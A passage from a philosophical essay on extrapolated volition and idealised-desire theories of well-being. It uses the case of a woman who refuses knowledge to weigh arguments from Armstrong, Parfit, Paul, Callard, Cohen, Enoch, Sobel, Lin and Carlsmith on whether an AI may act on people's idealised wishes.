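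Choosing an ideal self also does not fix who someone will be. If Greenie changes her mind later, she will have a new set of ideal selves, who take account of the commitments she has made since. This is sensible for most people, but it would not have satisfied the Russian nobleman, who wanted his young self's choice to bind his older self. Under this proposal, his older self would choose again.

### Extrapolating each person first

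Tarleton (2010) presents CEV as a way to avoid programming any particular moral theory into a machine. The machine would instead discover what goals we would want it to have after reflection. One way to do this would be to extrapolate every person completely before letting the extrapolated people negotiate, so that the AI works out what each individual wants before others can outvote her.

This would protect a person from her neighbors' wishes. If everyone else in the obscurantist's village wanted her to read, their wishes would not shape her extrapolation merely because there were more of them. It may also reduce the AI's reliance on the clause about growing up "farther together", which Muehlhauser and Helm call especially vulnerable. But her extrapolation would still need to include some other people, or it might produce the person she would become alone in Yudkowsky's padded cell.

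However, extrapolating individuals first doesn't protect her from her own extrapolated self, who negotiates on her behalf. If that self has stopped caring about ignorance, nobody in the negotiation will ask for it.

An AI could reverse the order and let people negotiate about how it should extrapolate them before it does so. The obscurantist could then defend her refusal while she still held it. But her neighbors would bring their present prejudices to the negotiation, and they might agree that nobody is allowed to leave anything out.

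### Counting wishes about who to be

Armstrong, whose seven imaginary selves ended up wanting to destroy all life, later worked on a more direct way to build a person's values. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces his research plan. The AI does most of the inferring of what someone prefers. Its designers supply the assumptions, definitions and method for combining the preferences into a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score.

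Armstrong would combine a person's preferences about her own identity with her other preferences. The obscurantist's wish to remain someone who refuses to learn would contribute directly to the result, alongside her wishes for a dry house and healthy children. It would not have to work as a rule about how to extrapolate her or need a later self's approval.

How well this protects her depends on how the designers combine the preferences. Here is an illustration with invented scores out of ten:

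| What the AI does | Her wishes about the world | Her wishes about who she is |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 4 | 10 |
| Uses forbidden knowledge to help her, but never tells her | 7 | 6 |
| Teaches her everything | 9 | 1 |

Even if her preferences stay the same, the best-scoring option depends on how much weight the AI gives her wishes about the world. If the AI adds the two scores equally, leaving her alone wins with 14 points, against 13 for helping secretly and 10 for teaching her. If her wishes about the world count double, helping secretly wins with 20, against 19 for teaching her and 18 for leaving her alone. If they count triple, teaching her wins with 28.

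Designers could prevent the last result by judging each option by the lower of its two scores. Helping secretly would then come first with 6 and teaching her last with 1, because a great improvement in her circumstances couldn't make up for losing nearly everything she cares about being. But the rule can be too protective. It would rank an option that scored 5 on both above one that scored 10 on her wishes about the world and 4 on her wishes about who she is. If the extra points stood for her daughter's recovery from an illness, she would probably want the second option.

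She could choose the weights herself, but the AI would again have to decide whether to ask her before or after she had read the books.

A commenter on the online post *CEV-inspired models* raises a different problem. The commenter would expect any theory to give considerably more weight to the desires a person approves of, but says that these often concern distant ideals, while the desires she disapproves of concern her immediate situation. Her approved ideal self might therefore be "completely unrealistic" and not what she would actually want. Suppose the obscurantist is proud of her ignorance but stops outside the school every afternoon to listen to the teacher reading aloud. If the AI gives most of the weight to her pride, it will protect the person she admires, who would not stop to listen.

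## Should the loss be accepted, or extrapolation given up?

No choice of advisors, delegates or weights guarantees that the obscurantist keeps everything she values about herself. One could keep extrapolating and accept that some people's extrapolated volitions will leave out part of who they are, or stop idealising people and work with what they want now.

### When the loss was a mistake

The best reason to accept the loss is that much of what disappears was based on error. Suppose a man has hated his brother for thirty years because he believed his brother stole their inheritance, and then learns that their father gave the money away. The hatred shaped his life, and everyone who knew him knew about it. But he hated his brother for something his brother didn't do, so he has no reason of his own to want an AI to protect the feeling.

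This argument also applies to the time cube man, but not to people who give up an ideal for the sake of consistency, or to the obscurantist, who is right that she doesn't know what is in the books.

A defender of extrapolation can add that ordinary life changes people just as deeply. Some students arrive at university devout and leave as atheists, or the reverse, and hardly anyone thinks the change has erased them.

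But a student who loses her faith gets to live with whatever she found instead. In personal CEV the actual person usually doesn't change, so she gets the results of the new attitudes without holding them, as when the obscurantist gets a library she hates. Giving her the new attitudes directly could be worse. Shemmer points out that it would be crazy for an informed self to want the actual person to wake up with a desire unconnected to anything she had wanted, planned or known. A student's change of mind at least makes some sense to her while it is happening.

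### If identity is not what matters

Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters starts from an imaginary operation. A man's body is failing, so surgeons divide his brain and put one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers, whose own brains have been destroyed. Both patients wake up with his character and seem to remember his life.

If only one half of the brain had survived, most people who accept a psychological view of identity would say that the man had survived too. With two survivors, he can't be both, because they are two different people, and there is no reason why he should be one rather than the other. So it seems that he is neither and has ceased to exist. Yet his relation to each survivor is just what it would have been if the other half had been lost. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that what matters is psychological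 connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause, whether or not identity is preserved.

Hummel (2018) defends a similar view in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*. He argues that we care about our future selves because of relations we have to them that are more important than identity. He quotes John Perry's observation that news of someone being run over by a truck tomorrow affects you quite differently once you learn that it will be you. This suggests that identity makes the difference, but Hummel argues that the other relations explain our concern.

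If this is right, it would be a mistake to reject an extrapolated self merely because she isn't the same person, though that was never the obscurantist's main complaint. A long extrapolation breaks many of the connections that Parfit thinks do matter, such as keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. He also thought that someone could reasonably care less about her own distant future because she would have fewer connections to the person living it. By the same reasoning, she could reasonably care less about what a distant extrapolated self wants. Parfit's argument therefore makes a modest extrapolation easier to accept and a very long one harder.

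### Being glad afterwards

People who have gone through a great change often say they would never go back. Frederick Douglass, who taught himself to read while enslaved in Baltimore, wrote that reading had at times felt like a curse, because it showed him his condition but no remedy. He envied other slaves their ignorance. But reading helped him escape and become one of the great writers of his century, and it would be absurd to wish on his behalf that he had never learned.

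The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to distrust such gladness as a general argument. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you can become a vampire. Your friends have already done it, and they tell you it is wonderful and you can't understand what it is like while you are human. Even if they are entirely sincere, becoming a vampire gives people a vampire's preferences, so their approval is partly a product of the change you are trying to evaluate.

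People can also be glad of opposite changes. One sister leaves the obscurantist's village for university and is delighted that she did, while the other throws away her schoolbooks, moves back to the village and is just as delighted. If being glad afterwards justified a change, it would justify both of these.

Paul's vampire case combines two difficulties. You can't know beforehand what the new life will be like, and living it will change the preferences by which you judge it. An AI might greatly reduce the first difficulty by predicting how the life would go. The second would remain, because even with a perfect prediction of the vampire's satisfaction, you would have to decide whether to judge by the vampire's preferences or your own.

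Paul suggests asking whether you want to discover what the new life would be like and who you would become. That is a sensible question for someone deciding whether to have a child. But the obscurantist wants to avoid that very discovery, so Paul's approach gives her a good reason to say no.

Hummel argues that a person can rationally make a transformative choice for someone else. He discusses cochlear implants, where parents may have to choose for a deaf child. But he argues that informed consent to a transformative treatment remains just as important when the person deciding can't imagine the outcome. Even if an AI could imagine the outcome much better than the obscurantist could, it would still need a reason to act without her consent.

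Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people for whom later gladness is better evidence. Someone takes a classical music class because she suspects there is something in the music that she can't yet hear. She doesn't love the music, so that can't be why she goes. And if she only wanted to impress her friends, she would have no reason to keep listening when nobody was watching. Callard thinks the student is acting on a reason that she knows she grasps only in part. When she comes to love the music, her later self completes something her earlier self began.

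Douglass fits this description well. He resolved to learn to read after hearing his master forbid the lessons, when he had little idea what it would do to him. The obscurantist who stops outside the school to hear the teacher reading aloud may fit it too, despite her pride. If she takes the long way home to pass the school, an extrapolated self who loves books is not a stranger to her. But if she crosses the road to avoid hearing, she isn't seeking anything those books could give her.

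Even for the aspiring music student, an AI shouldn't simply act on the wishes of the woman she is trying to become. That woman might want to hear Wagner three nights a week, but the student would fall asleep. In Callard's account, the student learns to value music through her own work, and a prediction of where that work will lead can't replace it. An AI could help by finding her a good teacher.

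### Would everyone else be better off?

*Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, the post that introduced the obscurantist, suggests another reason for accepting the loss. It asks anyone who wants to dismiss her desires as illegitimate for a convincing ethical argument, and says a utilitarian could argue that society would benefit from having no obscurantists. A woman who spreads her distrust of medicine might cause some of her neighbours to die.

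A commenter objected to the idea that final desires need an argument in their favour. The commenter asked by whose standard they would have to benefit society, and whether sexual preferences would need the same kind of argument or only obscurantism would. The poster replied that shunning knowledge is a special case because it makes almost any goal harder to achieve, which isn't true of sexual preferences. The poster made an exception for goals that directly conflict with learning, but was unsure whether those were legitimate.

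But the obscurantist has such a goal, because she values not knowing for its own sake. She may be willing to accept that her ignorance gets in the way of her other goals.

The benefit to society is also the wrong kind of reason. If she wanted the AI to burn down the school, it should refuse because of the danger to the children, but that danger wouldn't show that she wants something else deep down. An AI that changed its estimate of her volition whenever her wishes were bad for other people would no longer be estimating her volition, and she couldn't tell whether it had corrected her mistakes or put her neighbours' interests ahead of hers.

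### Keeping a character because it exists

Someone can refuse the loss without claiming that the obscurantist is better as she is. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something more valuable. He thought that a person who would always make the exchange cares only about the amount of value, not about the valuable thing itself. Cohen also thought that people can value something for its connection with their own lives, as he valued an old eraser that he had used for decades and didn't want to exchange for a better one.

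The argument seems even stronger for people than for erasers. If somebody offered to replace your wife with a kinder and funnier woman, you would refuse, however much kinder the other woman was. The same argument suggests that a single person's character, such as the obscurantist's, has a claim to continue even if the well-read woman would be more admirable.

Cohen didn't think the reason was absolute. Suppose a present character is worth 10 on some scale, and the character that would replace it is worth 12. Someone who wants to maximize value will choose the replacement. A conservative of Cohen's kind may keep the original, but might accept the replacement if it were worth 30.

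He also thought that only valuable things deserve to be conserved, and he said he didn't want to conserve injustice. His view therefore doesn't protect Fred's hatred of Steve. Whether it protects the obscurantist depends on whether her refusal has something good in it, such as loyalty to her village or a sense of mystery. Designers who love learning may be slow to see that good.

Perhaps this only makes fear of change sound respectable. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for such fears. Someone who thinks it would be bad to have either more or less of something should explain why the present amount happens to be right. Some obscurantists would pass easily because they would like to know less. Others would want to know neither more nor less than they do now. They could use Cohen's view to explain that their lives have grown around what they know. But they could have said the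 same whatever they happened to know, so this doesn't show that the present amount is a good one.

Cohen's argument is a stronger objection to changing the obscurantist than to consulting an extrapolated model of her, since consulting the model leaves her character unchanged. But the argument does give an AI some reason to be careful about altering the conditions that allow her character to survive. If the AI opens a library in every village because the extrapolated villagers want one, no one has to enter, but within a generation there may be nobody left who thinks as she does.

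### Why idealise at all?

A more drastic answer is to stop asking what anyone would want under better conditions. The poster who introduced the obscurantist recalls hearing a leading decision theorist worry that ideal advisor theories count the advisor's desires instead of the individual's. If a person's good depends on her desires, it seems natural to use the desires she already has.

David Enoch pressed this challenge in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to replace the battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on your watch, and a better watch will track it more reliably. But if your watch determined what time it was, replacing the battery would bring you no closer to the right time. Likewise, if a woman's desires make things good for her, there is no independent fact about her good for better-informed desires to track, so we need some other reason to prefer them.

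Enoch thinks that more plausible results are not enough to justify appealing to idealised desires. Any number of theories could be built to fit the same results, and a theory that abandons actual desires only when they lead to implausible ones looks ad hoc. He allows that philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value may be in a better position.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a reason for idealising that doesn't assume an independent good. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, and doesn't realise that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In one sense she doesn't want that marriage, because she wants the one she imagines. Giving her accurate information makes her desire a response to the real option. The idealisation aims to correct her beliefs about what each option would be like,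 and her desires still determine which is good for her.

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters can have him cleanse his palate between flavours and taste them in different orders without having any opinion about which flavour he ought to prefer. Sobel adds that anyone rigging a theory to give convenient answers would hardly choose full information, since critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

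He also denies that informed desires have to feel alien. A visitor would be very strange if she refused to ask local people about restaurants because the desires she might form as a result seemed threatening. The obscurantist is much like that visitor in her attitude to books. Sobel might say that she can't be rejecting the reader's life, because she has only a vague and perhaps false picture of it. She could reply that she knows her own life very well and wants to keep it, whatever the other one is like.

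His argument works for cases like Fred's diamond, but it may not support all of Yudkowsky's formula. It justifies showing someone what her options are like, but it doesn't obviously justify asking what she would want after fifty more years of growing up, because those years would change the person choosing as well as her understanding of the options.

Enoch wasn't satisfied with the reply and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which begins with the observation that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count.

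### The price of taking people as they are

Suppose an AI counts every desire a person actually has and corrects none of them. It would pass the glass of bleach to the man who wants to drink what is in it.

Hardly anyone will accept this, so people who reject idealised desires usually look for some other way to keep him alive. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel describes, counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake and the true facts about how to get it. The man wants to quench his thirst and stay alive. Bleach serves neither aim, so he gets water without the AI having to consult an imaginary version of him. The obscurantist also does well under this rule, because it counts her wish not to know as it stands.

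Enoch thinks that Hubin, too, needs to explain why desires for ends should count if other desires that a person actually has do not. A fairly good answer is that the man wanted what was in the glass only because he thought it was water, so the AI doesn't override him by ignoring the request. But the rule requires an AI to tell ends from means, and for someone like the time cube man there may be no clear distinction. The rule also doesn't help a person whose ends conflict, or Fred, whose hatred may be as much an end as his hope of being rid of it.

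Eden Lin proposes an alternative in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), which is roughly that whether something is good for you depends on your attitude to it in the possible world where you have it. Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. On Lin's proposal, we needn't ask what a fully informed version of him would want, because he likes the pineapple in the world where he eats it. Similarly, the thirsty man hates what is happening to him in the world where he drinks the bleach.

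Lin's theory is simple and avoids the strange authority of an ideal self, but it doesn't protect the obscurantist from being turned into a reader. In the world where the AI teaches her to love reading, she loves it, so reading is good for her there. If she would also like more things in that world than in this one, the theory implies that she would be better off converted. Because the theory gives up the imaginary reader's opinion, it matters how much the obscurantist would enjoy becoming that reader. A theory of well-being doesn't by itself require an AI to convert anyone, but an AI whose only aim was her well-being would have a reason to convert her.

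Shemmer's version of Railton's theory keeps informed advisors, but they may give only advice that they could justify, so they can hardly depart from what the person already cares about. He illustrates the drawback with a man who wants to see an action film and goes to the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler and less violent, and he would have had a wonderful time at a drama.

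Most of us would say the drama would have been better for him. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have given him a reason to want it, so Shemmer's version doesn't imply that it would have been better. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either this theory or some of our intuitions about well-being. A wasted evening matters little, but the same limit applies to his example of a man who hates gay people and would be much happier without the hatred. If nothing the man cares about gives him a reason to change, we can't use the theory to conclude that changing would be good for him.

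### Choosing without a fact to settle it

Anyone who decides to idealise still has to decide how. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that there may be no fact about which idealisation is the right one. He imagines a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its code. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that its goal hadn't changed. A person's values are tangled up with her beliefs and habits rather than stored in one place, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into a clear set. On this theory, her values are whatever the procedure produces, so one can't choose a procedure by checking whether it preserves them.

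Carlsmith pictures a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something the actual Carlsmith can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The example leaves open whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become an alien with human ancestry.

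A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it may see it as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had opened his eyes. The obscurantist and her well-read self would disagree about the forbidden books in the same way.

Carlsmith considers several ways of finding the right idealisation procedure. Giving a person full information seems neutral because it leaves out no facts. But he wonders whether an idealisation should force the whole truth on someone who cares little for it and would, given the chance, close off enquiry and keep her illusions. Letting her choose the procedure again raises the question of whether her present or her idealised self should choose, and a procedure that brainwashed her could easily leave her approving of brainwashing. It also seems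 arbitrary to stop at any particular point, such as what ten copies of her would conclude after a thousand years of thought, rather than a hundred copies after a billion years.

The idealised selves may agree more than this suggests. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it really would be a mistake for him to do so. Where they disagree, he treats them as possible advisors and decides for himself how far to trust each one, which he sees as partly an act of creation. A friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend can reject that self, because "your counterfactual self does not bind you."

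This allows the obscurantist to disregard the fact that a better-informed version of her loves books. One reader of the essay added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to a process of reflection, while people who are very unsure of their values mostly stand to gain. On that view, the obscurantist has little reason to defer, but Susan, who is torn between her prayers and a new life abroad, may have good reason to.

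Another reader objected that nobody chooses advisors from a position outside herself. The obscurantist will accept or reject her advisors based on attitudes she got from her parents and her village, and she didn't choose those either. That is true, but the well-read woman didn't choose the attitudes she started with either, so the objection isn't a reason to let the well-read woman choose instead.

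The greater difficulty is how an AI should act on Carlsmith's answer. If choosing among idealisations partly creates the person, an AI that chooses for her helps create her, however accurately it predicts each possible result. But if the AI waits for her to choose, she may never do so, or may base her choice on a simple mistake.

### Defining, advising and acting

The case for accepting the loss is weakest when extrapolation is used to define what is good, as in the theory described in LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*. If the obscurantist's good is whatever her extrapolated self wants for her, and that self doesn't miss the old convictions, then losing them isn't bad for her. Anyone who thinks the loss is bad for her already has a reason to reject the definition. Hubin's and Lin's views are serious rivals here, because a definition has to be right about unusual people too.

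Advice is much less dangerous, since she can ignore it. An AI might extrapolate a long way and tell her that she would enjoy the books and stop being proud of not having read them. She could then decide whether that sounded like an improvement. Shemmer's demand that an advisor be able to justify the advice applies here. But even advice carries a risk for her, because learning how she would react to the books tells her something about them, and she may not have wanted to know that either.

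Acting on someone's behalf is different again. If a friend asks for orange juice and you bring lemonade, as in Arbital's example, she can hand it back, but many decisions can't be undone. In 1979 an unconscious woman arrived at a hospital in Ontario after a car crash, bleeding badly. A nurse found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. The doctor gave her blood, which may well have saved her life. She sued him, and in 1990 the province's Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000.

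The court didn't have to decide whether the transfusion was good for her, or what she would have wanted if she had learned that her religion was false. The doctor could have been right about both and still lacked the authority to act. An AI that knows the obscurantist's extrapolated wishes may be in the same position. But a card like that covers only the person who carries it, and courts regularly order transfusions for the young children of Jehovah's Witnesses. An AI could respect the obscurantist's refusal for herself and still use one of the forbidden books to treat her daughter's fever.
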